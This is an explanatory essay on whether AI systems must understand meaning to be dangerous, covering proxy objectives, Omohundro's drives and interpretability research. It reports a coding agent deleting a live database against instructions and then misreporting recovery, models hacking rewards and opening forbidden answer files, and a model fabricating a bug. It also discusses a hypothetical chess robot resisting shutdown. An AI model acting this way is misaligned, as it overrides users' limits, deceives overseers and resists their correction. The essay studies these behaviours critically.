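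The lesson is harder to apply to AI. Knight's engineers could have found the old code by reading the program, but nobody writes out the rules by which a language model chooses its words, so inspection is less likely to reveal a fault in advance. But a language model reviewing Knight's orders might well have recognised that no customer wanted thousands of trades from one small order. A more capable system should make fewer mistakes of this kind, though each remaining mistake could do more damage if people respond by giving the system more authority, as Dennett expected.

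### An agent that deleted a database

Language-model agents have already done damage with access that their users gave them. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his public posts, the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

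Lemkin had told the agent not to make the change, but it still had the technical access to do so. Among the older systems, Knight's also had a limit that wasn't connected to anything that could enforce it. Keeping separate databases, or requiring a person to confirm every deletion, would have protected Lemkin's data even if the agent ignored his instructions.

The agent could read instructions in English and write working software, so it had far more functional understanding than MCAS or Knight's router, but it still wasn't reliable enough for the access it had. The deleted database did Lemkin little lasting harm because he could undo the damage, although the agent's false report might have persuaded someone else not to try. This single incident, known mostly from the user's own account, doesn't show how often such agents fail. An agent that gets around its permissions poses a different problem,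 because removing access may no longer be enough.

### When whatever directs the actuator can adapt

Lanier's claim that it doesn't matter what directs an actuator is plausible for a machine that repeats a fixed routine. Critics object that the claim fails once whatever directs the actuator can adapt. Stuart Russell, who took part in Edge's discussion of Lanier's essay, worried about machines that are good at pursuing bad goals. How well a machine pursues a goal depends on its program rather than the device the program controls.

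Lanier's own drones can illustrate the objection. Suppose someone sends 1,000 of them towards a city one at a time, and the defenders have closed all but five of 100 routes. If each drone takes a route at random, about 50 will get through. A program that records which routes have failed or succeeded would lose fewer than 20 drones, on average, before it found an open route, and it could send the rest the same way. The drones are identical in both cases, but almost 20 times as many get through in the second. If the defenders close that route, the program can look for another.

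Besides affecting the share of its acts that are wrong, an adaptive system may therefore act before anyone can stop it, or find a harmful use for an act that its designers thought was safe. The earlier estimate of damage doesn't allow for this, because it treats the time until someone stops the system as independent of what the system does.

Lanier could reply that if nobody can get the drones, no program can use them. His policy would work whether or not the thing directing them was intelligent, and in 2014 he thought no algorithm was yet good enough to run such an attack. However, the policy requires people to know which actuators are dangerous. They can recognise an assassination drone, but they can't judge how dangerous an email account is without knowing what will be using it. A simple program might use the account to send a weekly report, while a more capable one might use it to deceive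 an employee into transferring money.

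## Pursuing a goal that omits what people value

A capable program can do harm while pursuing an ordinary, well-meant goal that leaves out something people care about. Engineers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a measurable substitute, called a proxy objective. Stuart Russell explained the danger in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his contribution to the Edge discussion of Lanier's essay.

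Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, quoted the comment to describe its own position. Russell judged a machine's decision by how well its expected results score on the function the designer specified. A decision can therefore score very well and still be disastrous for people, without the malevolence that Searle and Brooks thought a threat required. Russell added that engineers would need to solve this problem even for fairly unintelligent systems that operate among people.

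### Dividing twelve units of water

Suppose a town has twelve units of water a day to divide among its farms (a), its factories (b) and its river (c). The true value of a division is ln a + ln b + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit given to one use is worth less than the one before, and the value falls without limit as any of the three amounts approaches zero. The best division is four units each, which is worth about 4.16.

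The engineers have meters on the farms and factories but none on the river, so they score the controller on ln a + ln b. They also require it to leave at least 0.01 units in the river. If the river starts with ten units, and the controller moves water out of it in equal shares, this happens:

| River | Farms and factories, each | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
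| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 5.995 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

The controller ends with a division of about 6, 6 and 0.01, which is much worse than the one it started with. It can get there without any concept of a river, by moving a little water at random, keeping the change if the score goes up, and trying again. Its functional understanding covers only the score and the amount of water it can still move.

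The score and the true value rise together until the river is down to four units. Engineers who tested the controller only over that range would conclude that it worked well. The last step in the table raises the score by 0.015 and lowers the true value by 2.29.

Small changes to the example show why Russell wrote "often" rather than "always". If the river had its own supply, the controller would gain nothing by interfering with it. If the engineers raised the river's minimum to three units, they would limit the controller's authority without changing its understanding, and it would stop at 4.5, 4.5 and 3, which is worth 4.11.

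It also matters whether the controller has to maximise the score. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that Russell's claim isn't obviously true if the variables only have to reach "plausible" values. A controller that stopped once its score reached 2.5 would leave about five units in the river, and the true value would again be about 4.11. But this isn't a complete solution, as the post's title suggests. If engineers told the controller to keep the score as close to 2.5 as possible, it might hoard water in case of a drought.

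### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and can change it only through a robot. The model assumes that:

- people's utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises
- the attributes compete for limited resources (a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute)
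- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall
- the robot's proxy utility depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and is continuous and rises with each of those
- the robot keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the highest possible value, or indefinitely if there is no highest value

The theorem also requires that, for every level of utility u, the states that are possible and worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Given this condition, the robot will eventually drive utility down to any level you name, as long as the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds whatever algorithm the robot uses and whichever J attributes the designers choose. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

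Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a way to recognise when the condition holds. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. The condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, if utility and resource use are each sums of separate terms for the attributes, and if the resources needed to raise an attribute by one unit never fall close to zero. The water example fits this pattern, although logarithms exist only for positive amounts, so a floor close to zero takes the place of a very low one. At the end, the river's sensitivity is 100 and the farms' is about one sixth, but the controller has no reason to return any water.

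Their own example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the proxy. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. In their simulation, every other pair of attributes also eventually leads to a loss.

The theorem doesn't apply if the true value of the water is simply a + b + c, because the compactness condition fails. Moving a unit from the river to a farm would then leave the total value unchanged, so the controller could do no harm. The theorem also doesn't guarantee disaster if the omitted attributes can't fall very low. It describes what happens in the long run, so it doesn't establish how soon the harm begins, and a robot that stops early may do only good.

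Designers can also require the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. However, the robot must then avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

The other remedy is for people to revise the proxy as the robot works. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for those in the proxy. People can then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, let the robot make small improvements, and revise the proxy when the sensitivity ranking changes.

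In the water example, farms and factories are the right choice while the river has ten units. Once the division reaches 4, 4 and 4, all three sensitivities are equal, and people should stop the controller. They can do so only if the controller works slowly enough for them to notice and doesn't prevent them from intervening.

### Why a chess robot might resist being unplugged

The water controller wouldn't stop anyone from refilling the river. But Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems would act to protect themselves and their goals, almost whatever those goals were. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

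His best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argues that preventing someone from unplugging the robot has a higher expected score than allowing it, because an unplugged robot wins no more games. If the robot predicts that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, stopping him permanently scores higher still, and its goal includes no reason to avoid killing him.

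The robot would also benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If someone tried to add checkers to its goal, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. It could do all this without fearing death or wanting money for its own sake.

Acting as Omohundro describes requires much more functional understanding than chess does. Deep Blue's world model, its internal representation of part of the world and how it changes, covered only a board and 32 pieces. It contained no state in which the computer was off, and no chess move affects a power cable. To act as Omohundro describes, a system needs a world model that includes the machine it runs on and the people who can turn it off. It must also predict that being off means fewer wins, and have an available action that affects whether it is turned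 off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post, rejects Omohundro's argument and objects in particular to applying it to the kind of AI that already existed. That objection is sound for an ordinary chess program.

Even a system with the right world model might not resist shutdown. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games, at five a day for 200 days. If the engineers mean to unplug it for good, it would lose five games by spending a day barricading the door, but could still win the other 995. If they only want to switch it off overnight, and would dismantle it if it resisted, it would win more games by cooperating. A machine whose task ends on Friday also has no reason to keep running on Saturday. Omohundro's argument shows that many goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. Whether the system acts on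 that reason depends on its goal, its predictions and its options.

Designers might also accidentally make a system seek resources by rewarding it for reaching a stage on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight reward of this kind can cause severe misalignment. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward, M, but the system must then spend a very long time in a state where it earns little. The designers mistakenly add a reward of M/20 for being at an intermediate stage. If M is 100 and each trip to the goal takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate stage earns 5 per step, so the system never leaves. It neglects the real goal even though the proxy includes that goal at full value.

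The best remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is for people to revise the machine's objective, but they could no longer do so if the machine resisted correction, as Omohundro expects.

### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks these stories are self-refuting. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he describes an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. He says such a story requires people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can work out how to rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. Pinker considers balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions to be part of intelligence, so he thinks engineers couldn't build a superintelligent machine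 without these abilities.

The objection works against a machine that is dangerous only because it takes requests too literally. But suppose the town's engineers add a program to the water controller that can predict exactly what the townspeople would say about any division of the water. If someone asks, the program will correctly answer that they want 4, 4 and 4. The controller will still drain the river if it chooses whichever division has the highest ln a + ln b. The predictions change the outcome only if the engineers also make the controller use them to choose the division.

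Pinker's own essay supports this reply. He says that people who fear domination by machines confuse intelligence with motivation, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He uses this to argue that a clever machine need not want power, but the same reasoning implies that it need not want to do what its users meant.

He could answer that a machine which takes instructions in plain language is different from a controller with a fixed formula. It gets its goal by interpreting people, and no company would sell a machine that ignored what its customers meant. This is a good answer, and that ability is much of why language models are useful. But the answer assumes that designers have connected the machine's understanding to its choices, and they may succeed only partly. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns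 a high score. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers must design the training tasks carefully, or a model may settle on an unintended solution that still scores well. This is called "reward hacking". A model could learn from text what people mean and also learn from its scores to earn a high score without doing what they meant.

On testing, Pinker points out that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. This is much like revising the proxy as the robot works, and it is a reason for optimism. However, learning from accidents depends on people noticing the harm, surviving it and being able to change the machine. Tests can also miss a problem, as they would have in the town if the river had stayed above four units. And companies don't always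 test what they put in control, as Knight Capital's failure to retest its old code shows.

Understanding can even make a machine more dangerous. A program that tampers with its own scoring has to figure out how the scoring works, and one that hides the tampering has to predict what its users will check. So the objection and the reply disagree about how often a model that knows what its user wants does something else to get a better score, and researchers can measure that.

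### Asking a model what its user wanted

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* by Sydney Von Arx, Lawrence Chan and Elizabeth Barnes. The paper describes how OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring of programming and research tasks. Asked to make a piece of code run faster, for example, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer. The researchers later asked o3 whether its approach matched the user's intentions, and it answered no all ten times.

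That counts against Pinker, because o3 could evidently tell what the user wanted. But the result comes from only one model, which was questioned afterwards. A model might judge its conduct correctly when asked without having done so while working. A better test is to tell the model what the user wants before it starts.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play text-based games with shortcuts planted in a simulated set of files, such as a hidden file with the answer to a word puzzle. Any use of a shortcut was recorded automatically. Across 21 games and 12 models, the average model used a shortcut in 17.2 per cent of its three-game runs. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, 8.5 per cent, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, 28.5 per cent.

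In a separate experiment on three of the games, the researchers gave five models the rules alone, an instruction to follow them strictly, or an explicit ban on hacking and unintended behaviour. Each stricter instruction reduced shortcuts, but even the ban didn't eliminate them. Models generally used shortcuts more as the puzzles got harder.

The researchers also told the models that their existence depended on winning and that failure would mean replacement. If the models had a strong drive to preserve themselves, this threat should have made them cheat more, but it had little effect, and Claude and Gemini cheated less. This is weak evidence against Omohundro's drives in these models, because they may not have taken the threat seriously.

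### A folder with the answers in it

Games are very different from the work people give agents. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, used 89 realistic programming and computer tasks. They copied each task's reference solution and scoring tests into a folder called "admin", as if someone had left them there by mistake, and installed software that logged every access to those files. Five models attempted every task under five conditions, for a total of 2,225 runs.

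In one condition the researchers added no instruction. In the others they added one of these:

- a warning that the environment might allow an unintended solution, which the model should avoid
- a warning about an unspecified information leak
- an order not to access solution or test files
- an order not to read the contents of the admin folder

With no instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5 per cent of its runs. The rate fell to 15.9 per cent with the general warning, 5.7 per cent with the warning about a leak, and zero with either order. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, opened the files in 44.9 per cent of its runs with no instruction and 25 per cent with the general warning. Four of the five models opened the files steadily less often as the instructions became more specific.

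Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. The general warning raised its rate from 47.7 to 59.8 per cent, and it still opened the files in 16.3 per cent of runs after the researchers told it not to read that folder.

The runs without an instruction are weak evidence of knowing misconduct. The researchers say that a note in the folder indicated that nobody should explore the folder, but the note, as they reproduce it, only explains what the files are for. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read a test file, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without it. A user could reasonably be satisfied with that.

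Researchers also can't tell from a logged access why a model opened a file. After the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, when an agent might just be looking through the files. But the software can detect only the planted shortcuts, so models may have found others.

In their written reasoning, the models justified what they did. After the general warning, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution might be an unintended exploit, then decided it was "valid problem-solving, not circumvention". After the warning about a leak, Claude Opus 5 consulted the reference solution, reasoning that the solution's method was different from its answer. After the order not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 noted that it had already run programs from the folder and reasoned that the order prohibited reading them but not running them.

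These models identified the relevant question, which was what the user had meant to rule out, and then settled on an answer that let them continue. That isn't the kind of elementary blunder Pinker described. But their written reasoning may not accurately explain why they acted, and Roth and colleagues chose these passages as illustrations, without reporting how often a model reasoned this way.

The rates support both sides. GPT-5.6 Sol's fall from 34.5 per cent to zero means that understanding an instruction can make a model safer, as Pinker would expect. Gemini's disobedience shows that understanding an instruction isn't always enough, assuming it understood the six-word sentence. The general warning is the most realistic condition, because designers usually don't know in advance which loophole a model will find. Under that condition, the models whose figures are given above still opened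 the files in about 16 to 60 per cent of runs. An agent's shortcuts can also affect people outside the test, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

### How much the result depends on the test

The same models can look very honest or very dishonest, depending on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two older benchmarks, with 100 samples each. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written specification, so a program can pass only by treating the tests as special cases. The models did that in 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. EvilGenie also measures how often models exploit the scoring of programming tasks, but none of the models did so in more than 2 per cent of them. GLM-5.2 exploited the planted files most often of the four but exploited ImpossibleBench least.

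Other studies also disagree about which models do this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested exploited its instructions in at least one of eight situations, and that Grok 4 had the highest rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did, while completing 86 and 88 per cent of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, at 13.9 per cent. A model with a rate of zero on one test may still exploit another, but the result does show that a model can be good at a task without exploiting the score.

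*SpecBench* (2026) matches the structure of Russell's argument more closely than the other tests do. Agents build whole programs, from small data readers to operating-system kernels, and can see one set of tests but not another. The visible tests are the proxy, and the hidden ones represent what the user wants. An agent that does well on the visible tests and badly on the hidden ones has pursued the proxy and missed much of what the user wants, as the water controller did.

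*SpecBench* also summarises a finding of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that bears on the reply to Pinker: additional reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploitation from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent. If that result holds more widely, a model's tendency to exploit its score depends heavily on what its developers reward, and a better understanding of people won't necessarily remove it.

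## Whether language models extract meaning from data

Some of the language models that opened forbidden answer files wrote as if they knew what their users had meant. People were already disputing whether a program trained on text can know what any of it means. Walid Saba, for example, based his argument that language models are harmless on the claim that they can't tell what is true. Since 2022, researchers have been able to test part of this question by looking inside a network for a representation of the world and altering it.

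### Learning to predict the next word

Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the next token after "The capital of France is" is "Paris", the penalty is about 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if the model gave it 0.9. A training program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the penalty, and repeats this throughout the text.

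The penalty depends only on the probabilities, not on how the model arrived at them. Suppose the model has to continue a story in which Anna put her keys in the drawer and her letter in the oven, then later went back for the keys and opened the … It could favour "drawer" because "keys" and "drawer" often occur together, or because it has kept track of where the keys are. If Anna had put the keys in the oven, keeping track would give the right answer but counting word pairs wouldn't. Training therefore favours keeping track wherever it improves prediction, but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do it.

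### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no amount of such training can teach a model what words mean. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an actual window in mind. The argument runs:

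1. Meaning connects expressions to something other than language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a connection from data that contains only one end of it.
4. So the model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

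The octopus can handle small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B has often said, and A may well be satisfied. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to tell her. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, answered "You’re not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

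Premise 3 is the weak point. A learner who reads that coconuts are hard, grow on palms and hurt when they land on someone's head might work out how coconuts relate to ropes, trees and skulls without being able to recognise one. Bender and Koller accept that models pick up a useful "reflection" of meaning, but they think the octopus would eventually fail because people keep saying new things, and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But an octopus that had worked out how levers and projectiles behave could answer new questions about catapults without memorising the replies or knowing what the words refer to.

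Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This counts against the octopus story but doesn't refute the argument, which covers only systems trained purely on form. Bender and Koller allow that a model might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from computer code paired with tests that give the right output for each input. Developers now train many models on images and reward them for programs that pass tests, so the argument, though it may still be sound, no longer clearly applies to the models that worry people.

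The octopus is also dangerous because it doesn't understand. A trusts it because it sounds like B, but it can't help her, and the bear eats her before she discovers the deception.

### Borrowed reference and inferential role

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply to arguments like the octopus argument, using a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. Many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered the axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind found them first. They still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano himself. A language model gets its words from people too, so its word "coconut" might refer to coconuts in the same way.

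A language model's words can borrow their reference from human speakers only if the model counts as a member of the community of speakers, and someone who thinks it has no intentions can deny that it is one. Borrowing reference also requires little knowledge. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, but might cut down a beech when sent to fell an elm. So even if a model's words refer, that is little evidence of what the model can do.

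Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, they argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. This is most plausible for words like "seventeen" and "Tuesday", which nobody learns by having the object pointed out. On this view, a system grasps "Tuesday" to the extent that it can infer from "today is Tuesday" that tomorrow is Wednesday and yesterday was Monday, and use those inferences for other purposes. This is close to functional understanding. To test for it, researchers have to check whether states inside the model stand in the right relations and affect what the model does.

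### Finding a board in a list of moves

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran such a test with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "D3, C5, F6" doesn't include the colour of the disc on each square, but nobody can tell which moves are legal next without working that out.

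The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares, with no rules and no board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times. To check for memorisation, they trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move. That copy did almost as well on those games.

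The researchers next looked for the board inside the network. After each move, every layer of the network holds a list of 512 numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a small program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. On new games, the best probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of the squares. A probe trained on the activations of an untrained network misclassified roughly a quarter, so most of the information came from what the model had learned rather than from the probe itself.

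A network might contain information that has no effect on its output, so even an accurate probe can't show that the model uses its information about the board. To test this, the researchers altered the activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then let the network finish running. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. On average, they differed from the moves legal on that board by 0.12 moves per position, compared with 2.68 for predictions made without the alteration. The alteration worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the new predictions couldn't have come from a similar game the model had memorised.

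Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that the network's representation of the board was easier to read than Li's team had thought. The network encoded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. A very simple probe could read this, and adding or subtracting a single pattern of numbers could change a disc in the representation.

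The model therefore had a world model of Othello and some functional understanding of the game, although it had received only form. This is good evidence against the view that predicting text can only produce word associations. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and 20 million games cover it far more thoroughly than any body of text covers human life. The experiment also doesn't show that the model's symbols were about Othello, because they would have worked equally well for any other activity with the same structure, as Searle said of a chess computer's symbols.

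### Accurate predictions from a wrong map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a model can predict very well without a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always proposed a legal turn and usually found a valid route between two points.

The researchers then checked whether the models were internally consistent. A model with a coherent map would allow the same onward journeys after any two routes that end at the same intersection, and a different set after routes that end at different intersections. The taxi models often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that a model's directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass above other streets.

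Because of its faulty map, a model trained on efficient routes handled detours badly. When the researchers forced a detour on about one turn in a hundred, its success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two thirds. At that rate, about one in three 40-turn trips would include a detour, so on trips of that length the model would have failed almost every time it was diverted. A model trained on random wandering did much better, probably because its training data covered more of the city. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games passed the consistency tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

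In a 2025 paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits of planets around stars, and it accurately predicted the planets' next positions. Newton explained such orbits by a force that grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The researchers gave the model a little extra training to predict forces, then looked for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The formula they found was nonsensical, and it was different for each sample of solar systems.

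Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. When they gave a model a little extra training to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board that was wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one. The model seems to have tracked what mattered for the next move and represented the rest less accurately. This is compatible with Li's results, because a probe tests whether information can be extracted from a network, which doesn't mean the network readily uses that information when it learns something new, as Vafa's test measures.

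The failures show that fluent prediction is weak evidence of a good map, though larger models may not have equally bad maps, since these models were small and each was trained on a single kind of data. A model may work well until something unexpected happens, such as a road closure, and give a taxi passenger no warning. Melanie Mitchell worries about driverless cars for the same reason.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

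Researchers have now run similar experiments on the kind of model that people use. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a study of its own Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) looked for the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

They began by asking how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model goes on to write. The table of these effects is a Jacobian, a standard object in calculus. Because the effects vary with context, the researchers averaged them over 1,000 prompts and over the present and all later positions in the text:

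J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(earlier layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h is the list of activations at a given layer and position. Multiplying h by J, and then applying the step that normally turns the final layer into scores for words, gives a ranked list of the words that the activations tend to make the model produce, immediately or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

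When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with an equally strong "ant" component changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

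The researchers tested whether the "spider" component also partly encodes the answer, eight, by comparing the effects of swapping the animal and swapping the answer directly. The animal swap took effect earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the animal to calculate the number of legs.

The same component could also serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model named. This fits Piantadosi and Hill's theory, since the inferences changed together when the concept changed. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected.

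Another experiment used passages in Spanish that never named their language. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model and gave it different tasks:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
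| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | yes | yes |

The swap changed the model's answers about the language but not its ability to write in it. Much of what the model does apparently relies on other information that the lens doesn't pick up. People can also describe and deliberately use only a small part of what their brains do, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains. For instance, they can report a plan to go shopping, but not the adjustments that keep them upright.

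Gurnee and colleagues compare the states they found to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available in the brain for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. The lens finds only concepts with single-token names, and it lists them without showing how they fit together, so a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" wouldn't show who bit whom.

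Outside checks matter because Anthropic was studying its own product. Nanda, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose internal numbers are public. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results but offers no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are more enthusiastic. They liken the finding to the discovery that a model trained on written chess games contains an encoding of the board and an estimate of the opponent's rating.

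Researchers at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible AI consciousness, conclude in the same collection that a model might be able to reason with information and report it without experiencing anything. If so, Claude could understand spiders functionally but not consciously. Grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to, is also unsettled, since a model could learn from text alone that spiders have eight legs and ants have six.

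### "Alive", "person" and "harm"

Searle's and Brooks's arguments concern machines with no concept of a person or of harm, so it matters whether language models have anything like these concepts. The evidence is thinner than for spiders and countries. *When Language Models Fall in Love*, a 2023 paper by Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle, tested how models handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. Models predicted that animate things would behave as they usually do. When a story presented a peanut as being in love, the models began to treat it as animate, though less fully than people do. So they can track which characters count as living in a story, but this doesn't require a concept of death.

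*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025), identified one pattern of activation that tracked whether a request was harmful and another that led the model to refuse. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern made models classify harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal pattern made them refuse requests without changing how they classified them. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, weakened the refusal pattern but left the classification in place, so a model can classify a request as harmful and still carry it out.

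Gurnee and colleagues found a closer link between moral concepts and conduct. They placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in a series of situations where an agent looking for software bugs had found none and created one by editing the code. The model then had to summarise the agent's progress. It scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The researchers then trained the model to write about honesty and other principles if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect.

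The score fell to 0.07, even though nobody asked the model to reflect during the test. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" now appeared more often through the lens before the model answered. Removing the components for those and similar words raised the score to 0.22.

These internal states affected whether the model was honest, so the moral words in its output are not just decoration. But developers trained this effect into the model, and researchers removed it by deleting some components. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model would resist losing it. None of these studies shows that a model represents a person as someone whose death would matter, which is what Türk meant when he said that machines cannot understand the value of human life.

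### The dilemma for the requirement

People who say that a machine must understand meaning before it can be dangerous face a dilemma about language models. If the models have functional understanding, they may already meet the requirement, so it can't reassure anyone worried about them. If they don't, they can do everything they do now without it, including writing working software and, in the case of OpenAI's agents, attacking Hugging Face. At least some serious harms would then be possible without understanding.

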